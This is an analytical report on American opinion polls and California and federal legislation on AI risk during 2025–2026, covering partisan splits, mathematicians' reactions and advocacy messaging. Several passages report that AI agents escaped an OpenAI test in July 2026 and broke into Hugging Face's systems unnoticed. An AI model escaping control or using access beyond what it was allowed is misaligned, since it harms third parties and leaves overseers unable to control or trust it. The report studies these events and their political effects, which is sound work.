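The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) does deal with catastrophe. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters at about the same time as Pew, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another figure, the 25% who thought extinction likely but did not name AI, leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Voters who expect extinction are therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

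Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will remain theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits their theory, but the answers came from voters in general. We would need answers from programmers and factory workers to know whether exposure had changed their minds. Voters may have read more about layoffs in those two industries.

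Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls taken before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. The comparison is a good reason to expect sudden anger after an AI disaster. But the voters who turned against Republicans were angry about the change to abortion rights itself, and did not have to infer a larger danger from it.

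### Why AI users seem both calmer and more frightened

Surveys appear to disagree about whether people who use AI worry about it more. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Among those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A year later, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that people who had used tools like ChatGPT were less concerned about AI, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, after controlling for factors such as sex, income, education and party. Users were also more in favour of developing AI further, by almost a full point.

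Both results could be right, because the surveys covered different fears. Palm and colleagues' scale has eight possibilities, including faked election pictures, phone scams, a threatened job, a robot that recommends cancer treatment, and robot kittens that teach small children to read. Its closest item to a distant risk is robots becoming conscious, and it has no question about extinction. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every day could be relaxed about a robot nurse but impressed enough by the chatbot to wonder what its successors might do. The surveys also took place a year apart, and by 2024 many more ordinary people had tried the tools.

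Age could explain YouGov's result. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, against 30% of those aged 65 or over, and younger people tend to use AI more. Users and non-users were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), which may suggest that users aren't just more anxious in general. This doesn't rule out age as the explanation, because worry about nuclear weapons did not vary with age either.

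Age probably does not explain the whole gap between frequent users and non-users, however. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 30 points, so for age alone to produce the 26-point gap between frequent users and non-users, nearly all the frequent users would have to be under 30 and nearly all the non-users over 65. The rest may come from an interest in technology rather than experience of AI. People who followed technology news in early 2023 would have been quick to try ChatGPT and to hear that scientists were worried about it.

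All of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that they question each person only once. If users are calmer than non-users, using AI may have calmed them, or calm people may have been more willing to try it. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American surveys, has the same problem and recommends panels or studies built around particular events. The wording of its question about losing work to AI also changed. In 2018 the question mentioned the respondent's family as well as the respondent, and unusually many people agreed. That may be a small sign that people do worry on behalf of "people like them", or only that a question about several people gives more reasons to say yes.

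### The missing study

No published study appears to have surveyed the same people about distant AI risks before and after AI harmed them. The claim's central assumption, that such harm makes people fear later risks, is therefore untested.

The closest existing work, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), followed 114 AI users for more than a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both ended weaker. Their average score for negative attitudes rose slightly at first, from 3.45 to 3.54, and then fell to 3.17. These people seem to have got used to AI, much as Gwern would predict, but the study offers no evidence about people who lost something because of it.

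A panel study can also mislead if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed a group of museum workers from 2023 to 2026, as it shrank from 23 to 19. Both collection researchers dropped out, one of whom had been among the strongest opponents of AI. The remaining group sounded less hostile to AI, perhaps partly because that opponent had left. In a study of harm, people who had lost their work to AI might well be the hardest to reach a year later.

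A proper test would also have to be large. Suppose researchers ask 5,000 workers about extinction and 2% of them lose their jobs to AI over the next year. That is only 100 people. If 27% of them thought extinction likely, as in The Argument's poll, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow this somewhat, but a modest change would still be easy to miss. The researchers would also need to compare these 100 people with workers who kept similar jobs, since a year of new AI models and news could change anyone's mind.

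Researchers can't put people out of work to see how their views change, but they can help people imagine a harm. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which AI turned distant policy risks into scenarios personalised for each participant. These made the risks feel 0.30 to 0.53 standard deviations closer than an ordinary written scenario did, among people who disliked AI as well as those who liked it. The effect on participants' attitudes was clear in the second experiment, but in the first it was small enough to be due to chance. Feeling that a danger is close does not always change what people think of it, and experiencing real harm may not always do so either.

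### Mathematicians in October 2026

Mathematicians are a useful case because AI disrupted the work they care about most, and many of them wrote about it immediately. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI models rate as the most important in mathematics. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes mathematicians as divided between excitement and alarm.

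These people had lost the unsolved problems around which they had planned their careers and trained their students, though few had lost a salary. Whether that loss counts as harm is debatable, but it is certainly closer to harm than reading about somebody else's layoff.

The blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in short reactions and published them in order of arrival, from 8 October, as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Three of the first six contributors wrote about loss or damage to mathematics. Nicholas Williams felt that an era was ending, and found this sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton was angry, and said that if OpenAI wanted to wreck the profession, the release was "a great way" to do it.

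The other three were mostly astonished. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions and concluded that mathematicians must broaden their idea of what they do. Xiaolei Wu read the list of problems in group theory and saw that almost all the major ones had been solved, about a year earlier than he had expected.

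None of the six mentioned a danger to society beyond mathematics. That is suggestive, but the sample is small. If one in five mathematicians would have mentioned such a danger, there would still be about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of six chosen at random would do so. These six were also not chosen at random, but were the quickest to reply.

Even with a complete count of the hundred-odd reactions, we could not estimate how many mathematicians fear an AI catastrophe. The contributors were volunteers, and the hosts had asked for their gut feeling about a mathematical announcement, so someone very worried about extinction might have written only about mathematics. Nobody had recorded what the same people thought in September, either. The collection is good evidence of what came to mind first, which for half of the early contributors was the fate of their own subject.

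An organised protest had the same focus. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the norms of scientific research, but did not mention any risk that such capable systems might pose to everyone else.

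In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) did make the connection. He thought the association was wrong to complain that nobody had asked for the proofs, but he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to control the pace of progress, work out alignment and prevent "a catastrophe for our whole civilization", and he was glad that they increasingly did so. However, he had been worried about AI well before October and had just announced a university course on alignment, so the release gave him another occasion to express an existing fear.

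### When one harm becomes evidence of another

Some climate studies suggest why people who are harmed often connect the harm only to its immediate cause. In *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses*, Demski, Capstick and colleagues (2016) found that British people who lived through the floods of the winter of 2013–14 saw climate change as a greater risk and were more willing to support policies against it. The prime minister and the national media had publicly linked those floods to climate change, so the victims heard this explanation while they were still recovering.

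Howe and colleagues' review includes a later British study that supports this reading. People who had been through a flood tended to feel more threatened by climate change, and the experience made those who blamed climate change for the flood more willing to act. Where the link to climate change was missing or disputed, disasters often had no such effect. A flood in Boulder, Colorado, did not change local opinion about the climate, and the 2012 drought in the American Midwest did not change the beliefs of farm advisers there.

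How badly people feel a disaster has hurt them may matter too. In four American communities struck by tornadoes or wildfires, feeling personally harmed by the disaster predicted people's views on climate change, but living close to it did not. This gives the claim some support, although people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to report harm.

Somebody harmed by AI has to accept more before fearing its later risks than a flood victim does before fearing climate change. The flood victim needs to accept only that climate change made the flood more likely. Ines, the hypothetical illustrator, lost her commissions because AI did what its users wanted, whereas advocates fear extinction because a future AI might not do what its users want.

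If this is right, some AI harms should raise fear of later risks more than others. An office manager whose AI agent ignores instructions and deletes the company's records has seen a small version of the problem that advocates describe, and may find a larger version easier to imagine. A worker replaced by an AI that follows instructions has mainly seen an employer cut costs. Nobody has yet compared people in these two positions, so this remains a guess, though the flood research gives it some support.

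The evidence so far suggests that being harmed by AI mostly makes people more worried about that harm. It can also strengthen their belief in a larger danger, though probably only slightly, when they have no settled opinion and someone they trust explains the connection. On LessWrong, a colleague described mathematicians who came to think catastrophe more likely after watching AI take over their work and hearing a friend explain what that might mean for everyone else.

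## How opinion and law moved after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI frightened many people but injured few of them. That makes the year a rough natural experiment, because it separated alarm from injury, two possible causes of changed opinion that normally occur together. If people fear later risks only after AI has hurt them or people like them, the incidents of 2026 should not have changed most opinions.

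In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. The company was imaginary, so the break-in only demonstrated what the model could do. In July, AI agents escaped from a controlled test run by OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

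More reports on the incident followed in August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued his public warning, and OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the same day. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that by 16 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had called for slower development.

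The July incident harmed a company, but few members of the public lost anything because of it. Most Americans who became more afraid of AI that summer had probably read about the danger rather than suffered from it. But the summer is far from a clean test of whether only harm changes minds, because some people were losing work to AI and an election campaign was under way.

### Comparing like with like

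In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, as the radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023). In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. Although the figures are similar, they can't be compared to tell whether opinion changed, because it is easier to agree that something could happen someday than to be concerned about it.

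Another pair of polls gives mixed evidence on whether Americans warmed to AI during 2026. The share who thought AI had been bad for society was 43% in a YouGov poll in February and March and 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September. But half the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, and only 11% called AI's effect positive, compared with 29% in YouGov's.

Several pollsters asked the same question more than once. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* tracks how many people are confident that AI will act in the public interest. The table also includes repeated questions from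 Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | All of them, and three years of other news |
| YouGov: the same (conservatives) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | The same |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | Mythos only |
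| Rutgers: confident in AI | About 46%, late 2024 | 46%, August 2026 | Mythos and the July incident |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | The September warnings |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | All of them |

Only liberals' opinions clearly changed. The Reuters/Ipsos rise of three points could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll had the same, the margin on the difference between them is about four (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2). Pew's two-point rise is also within its margin. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to explain by chance, because even if each YouGov poll had included only 250 liberals, the margin on the difference would be about nine points.

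The rise among liberals may have been uneven, as it was in the country as a whole. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. A year later the figure was 36% in a survey with almost the same wording, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes. So concern seems to have fallen after the first excitement over ChatGPT, and most of the later rise probably came after the end of 2024.

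Opinion was fairly steady just before the incidents. In a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 53% of people felt cautious about advances in AI, and 54% told YouGov (2026) the same in early April 2026. Gallup reports that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, after two years of becoming more positive, and that the drop was largest among young adults. A yearly survey can't show whether this happened before or after July.

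Workers did not become more afraid for themselves in the early years either. In four surveys between July 2023 and 2025, YouGov found that 34% or 35% were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If people feared AI mainly because of personal harm, one might have expected this figure to rise before fear of extinction did. Gallup later found more workers afraid that technology would make their jobs obsolete, so fear of job loss and fear of extinction may since have grown together.

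Many of the most quoted polls of September 2026 had no earlier results to compare with, so they show how worried people were after the incidents but not how much that worry had grown. For example, in Politico's poll of 13–15 September, 17% of adults thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

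Polls also differed on how drastic a remedy people wanted, mostly because they offered different answers. When Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and carrying on, 48% chose to pause and 31% to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that people wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Many of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll would presumably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

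Support for AI regulation was already high before the incidents, so the break-in at Hugging Face did not create it, though it may have affected public opinion. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults about AI regulation, and 65% said the government had done too little. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

### The incident, the warnings or the coverage

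If the break-in itself alarmed people, concern should have jumped in late July and August. If the insiders' warnings alarmed them, the jump should have come after 8 September. If people mostly respond to how much they hear about a subject, concern should track the amount of news coverage, whatever its content.

Polls show little sign of a jump in opinion in August. Rutgers found overall confidence in AI at 46% that month, about the same as in late 2024. The share of people angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, but over nearly two years, so most of the rise could have come before July. The Reuters/Ipsos series, which began in March, reached its highest figure in September.

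The September warnings reached people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its findings by citing that week's series of warnings. About half of Americans in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

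The timing therefore favours the warnings slightly over the break-in, but the two are hard to separate. Lichtenberg observed that more senior people had given Coxon's warning before, with much less effect. The July incident is an obvious possible reason why the warning had more effect in September 2026, since the idea that AI might escape human control sounds less like science fiction a few weeks after some AI agents have escaped. The mathematics is another possible reason, since people could read on the same day that Coxon had resigned and that AI had solved one of the most famous problems in the world.

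Newspapers also had other reasons to write about AI. The midterm elections were due on 3 November, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note that data centres had become an issue in major races. AI use was also growing. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, which advocates might not have expected after a story about runaway agents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He had presumably heard about rogue agents by then, but he pictured driverless trucks on the motorway day and night, doing what their owners wanted.

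The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to survey the same people before and after the incident, which would help a great deal. It interviewed 1,330 people in the spring, and 1,241 of them answered again between 16 June and 19 July, about half of them before the end of June. If Annenberg interviews them a third time, it can see which individuals became more worried after July and whether they had already disliked AI in the spring.

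Until then, the polls give mixed support to the idea that people can be alarmed without being hurt. The rise among liberals is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that only harm changes minds, because AI cannot have injured close to a fifth of American liberals by September 2026. But conservatives were exposed to the same frightening news and, as a group, were no more concerned than three years before.

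### How the parties came apart

For most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Democrats and Republicans worried about AI about equally, with Republicans, if anything, slightly more worried. According to a Pew analysis reposted by prorevnews (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but their concern had fallen by nine points since 2023 while Democrats' had grown. By June 2025 the two were level. Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

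By September 2026 they were far apart on some questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one of the widest gaps, on whether the risks of AI are very serious, and the AP-NORC poll that Labow described found another. The questions in the table differ, so they give only a rough idea of the gap's size.

| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
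|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

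The third row predates the July incident and even Mythos, so neither can have started the split. That question was about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Still, the parties had probably begun to diverge by the spring.

Rutgers found that between late 2024, when Joe Biden was still in office, and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure hardly moved. The change of president is a likely cause of both shifts. People often trust a powerful industry more when their own side is in charge of supervising it, and neither shift requires anyone to have learned anything new about AI.

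Politicians also gave their supporters different signals. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules against grave harm, as Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A voter with no firm view on superintelligence can adopt the position of a politician they already like.

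AI also became tied to older partisan disagreements. In YouGov's survey of February and March, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 70% and 44% about its effect on economic inequality. Democrats who dislike data centres for these reasons may be more willing to believe other bad news about the companies that build them. The parties also differ over remedies. In May, a Fox News poll found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

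American opinion on climate change followed a similar course. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of each party thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. Most of that gap opened because Democrats became more convinced, while Republicans stayed put or drifted slightly the other way. YouGov's figures on AI and extinction show the same pattern. The figure for liberals rose by 19 points and the figure for conservatives fell by one, so liberals went from three points below conservatives to 17 points above them. That 20-point shift took three years, whereas the climate gap grew by some 35 points over about ten years.

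Once liberals and conservatives had divided over climate change, disasters did little to narrow the gap. If AI follows the same pattern, the next incident may frighten liberals further and leave conservatives unmoved, even if both groups live equally close to the damage.

But the AI split is shallower so far. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, against 70% of Harris voters, a modest gap by the standards of American politics. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Neither party had a clear lead in trust on the issue. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. On climate change, the companies with most to lose from regulation spent years casting doubt on the danger, whereas the heads of the leading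 AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown. Conservative voters who trust business more than campaigners might find those calls harder to dismiss.

### Two readings of one break-in

Writers disagreed about the July incident as much as voters did, and not only along party lines. *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, published an article headlined "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". The journalist Eoin Higgins, who also writes from the left, argued that people had read far too much into the incident.

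Both sides accept that the agents got out and entered another company's systems. They disagree about how much we can infer about future agents from this break-in.

A reader who sides with *The Nation* can point out that advocates had predicted this kind of behaviour for years, while critics had often called it fantasy. A theory deserves more credit when it correctly predicts something surprising.

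Those who think people have read too much into the incident can reply that it was also a failure of ordinary computer security. A company ran a risky test behind barriers that proved too weak, and better barriers might have prevented the incident. People eventually noticed, and the agents seized nothing their makers couldn't take back. On this view, the right response is to hold OpenAI responsible, much as Cal Newport proposed, and the incident is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

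Both readings are partly right, because the incident bears on some steps of the argument that AI threatens human extinction and not on others. It is good evidence that AI agents can act against their makers' wishes in ways that matter outside a laboratory, and that a leading company can fail to notice. It is much weaker evidence that AI will become capable enough to defeat every human attempt to stop it. Sceptics who had doubted that agents could act this way ought to have become less sceptical, but those who doubted only that AI would become so capable had little reason to.

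The word "deniers" in the headline probably did not help. It comes from the argument over climate change, and conservative readers can tell from it which side the writer is on before they reach the evidence. The incident also met only some of the eight conditions set out on LessWrong for an effective warning shot, since people disagreed about what to blame and hardly anyone felt it personally.

### What moved the lawmakers

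California offers the best comparison between laws that followed present harm and laws aimed at catastrophe, because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both kinds within about a year.

The first was SB 1047, which the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely, and they could have been sued if it caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. No such disaster had happened. The bill came from researchers' and campaigners' arguments about what future models might do, and it passed both houses of the legislature.

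Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it picked out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His stated reasons concerned the design of the bill, although many sceptics had lobbied for the veto and it is often remembered as a victory for them.

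Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety work. Wiener wrote a narrower bill based on that approach, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or impose broad liability.

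So a law about distant risks passed without a disaster to prompt it, which would be surprising if only harm moved legislators. To get it passed, its supporters gave up most of what would have forced companies to change their models.

SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, had a different origin. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with one, and his mother campaigned for the bill. While legislators were considering it, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, about eight and a half months after its introduction, whereas a law on catastrophic risk was signed about 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

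SB 243 focuses on the harm that led to it. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue if a company breaks the rules. But the law doesn't cover AI that escapes control, helps to build a weapon or resists a shutdown. Even on children's use of companion chatbots, the legislature got less than it wanted, because Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed SB 243.

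Harm does not always produce such a narrow rule. The 1938 drug law required proof of safety for every new drug, not only for mixtures like the one that had killed people. An equivalent AI law would have required developers to prove any new model safe before releasing it. California's legislators instead wrote a rule for one kind of product, perhaps because the deaths seemed to result from the purpose of companion chatbots rather than from AI in general.

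The federal proposals of late 2026 complete the comparison.

| Measure | What came before it | Outcome | Does it reach distant risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Warnings about future models | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes |
| SB 53 | The veto and an expert report | Law, September 2025 | Yes, mostly through disclosure |
| SB 243 | Deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots | Law, October 2025 | No |
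| Three federal proposals | The July incident and the September warnings | None had passed by 4 December 2026 | Yes |

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, describes the three federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.

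The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the incident and the warnings helped to produce these texts. One provision of the SAFE AI Act fits the July incident particularly well. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The first famous loss of control caused neither, so an incident like it would have to qualify in some other way, for example because the model had deceived its developer.

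The four cases suggest that legislators respond to what an incident resembles as well as to how much suffering it causes. The deaths of teenagers were far worse than anything that happened in July, and they led to rules about conversations with lonely children. The proposals that followed the break-in, which injured no one, would let the government stop a dangerous model. But laws passed faster after people were harmed, and the proposals closest to what advocates want have not become law. There are only four cases, and three come from one state.

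Public support alone has not been enough to pass them. In August, Rutgers found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation. Most Americans had wanted more government action since at least the spring, but few ranked AI among their top issues. When The Argument discussed its own poll on this, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make voters care more.

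The split between the parties is the other obstacle. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter in early December, and any of the three bills would need the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI down. Congress and the president only had to agree in 1938 that medicine should not kill people, whereas members of Congress in 2026 would first have to agree that the agents in July were a sign of something worse. Their voters were increasingly divided on that.

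## What the pattern implies for safety advocacy

Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI worries them. Advocates who want new laws therefore need to focus less on spreading worry and more on getting it to influence how people vote and which bills legislators pass. They disagree about how. Some want to talk about jobs and children, while others want to keep warning of extinction. Still others look for stories that make future dangers easy to picture, or prepare to respond to the next serious incident. One organisation could do all of these, but money and public attention are limited, and some of the approaches conflict.

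### Leading with present harms

The most direct evidence for talking about present harms is the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran the test to find out how to mobilise the public. They expected messages about jobs and children to do well, because a Seismic survey a few months earlier had suggested they would.

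On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took an online survey that compared 18 short messages about AI, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, picked at random, and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). Making people choose helps because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

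Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it came only fourth.

This kind of ranking can't show how well any message works. If the jobs messages would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction messages 10, extinction would still come last, though an advocate would lose little by using it. The test had no comparison group that read nothing, and it measured which messages people picked, not whether they signed anything. But the order is probably real, because extinction also came last in the British trial of 3,467 adults, which randomly assigned people to different AI harms.

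The messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with an AI-designed weapon is a distant risk too, so people evidently don't reject every warning about the future. They may find weapons easier to take seriously because they already know what weapons do.

The jobs theme ranked first, but it also has a weakness. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. Someone who takes a warning about AI and jobs seriously may therefore sign up for a course without putting any pressure on legislators.

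*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how concern about present harms might still lead to protection against catastrophe. Public anger about teenagers' suicides could lead to compulsory safety tests before a model's release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers on a model that helps people make weapons. The paper compares this with environmental policy, where separate worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies grew into one lasting political cause.

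The main objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that legislators may stop at the first step. Its example is age restrictions on chatbots, a shallow measure that could satisfy the public while leaving larger dangers unaddressed. California's companion chatbot law came close to that. The drug law of 1938 went further, covering every new medicine, but its supporters already had a broad bill ready when the deaths occurred.

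Advocates may be able to raise both present and future harms if they put them in the right order. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August. One sequence worked with every group. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the escape of OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophes. The escape connected the present to the future because it had really happened and resembled what advocates fear. These were focus groups, however, and the favourable reactions may not last until the next election.

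### Continuing to warn of extinction

If extinction messages mobilise so few people, advocates may have reason to drop them. Critics who put present harms first have a further reason to want this, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

The University of Zurich study that found people more concerned about immediate dangers was designed to test the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

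People in each experiment were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first saw five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second saw five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, the third saw five about benefits, and the fourth saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

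The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The third experiment repeated every measure.

| What people rated | Scale | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
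| How serious immediate harms would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |
| How likely immediate harms are | 1 to 10 | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. This effect is modest, but so was the treatment, which consisted of only five headlines.

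Only the third row gives critics any support. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious, but the larger third experiment found no such effect. The effect in the second experiment also narrowly failed a stricter test, which Hoes and Gilardi applied because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

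The Zurich result and the message test don't necessarily give conflicting advice, because they address different questions. The message test measured which warning would do most to make people act, while Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a warning about extinction makes people care less about other harms. Both results could be true of the same person. Ines, the illustrator who lost her commissions, could read about extinction, find it a little more plausible and stay just as angry about her income. If somebody then offered her one petition about extinction and another about illustrators' pay, she might sign only the one about pay.

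The experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that they did not measure how editors, charities or regulators divide their time and money, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at this wider kind of evidence and found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and had sometimes grown. That is reassuring, but attention to both could have grown because AI itself became more important. Nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

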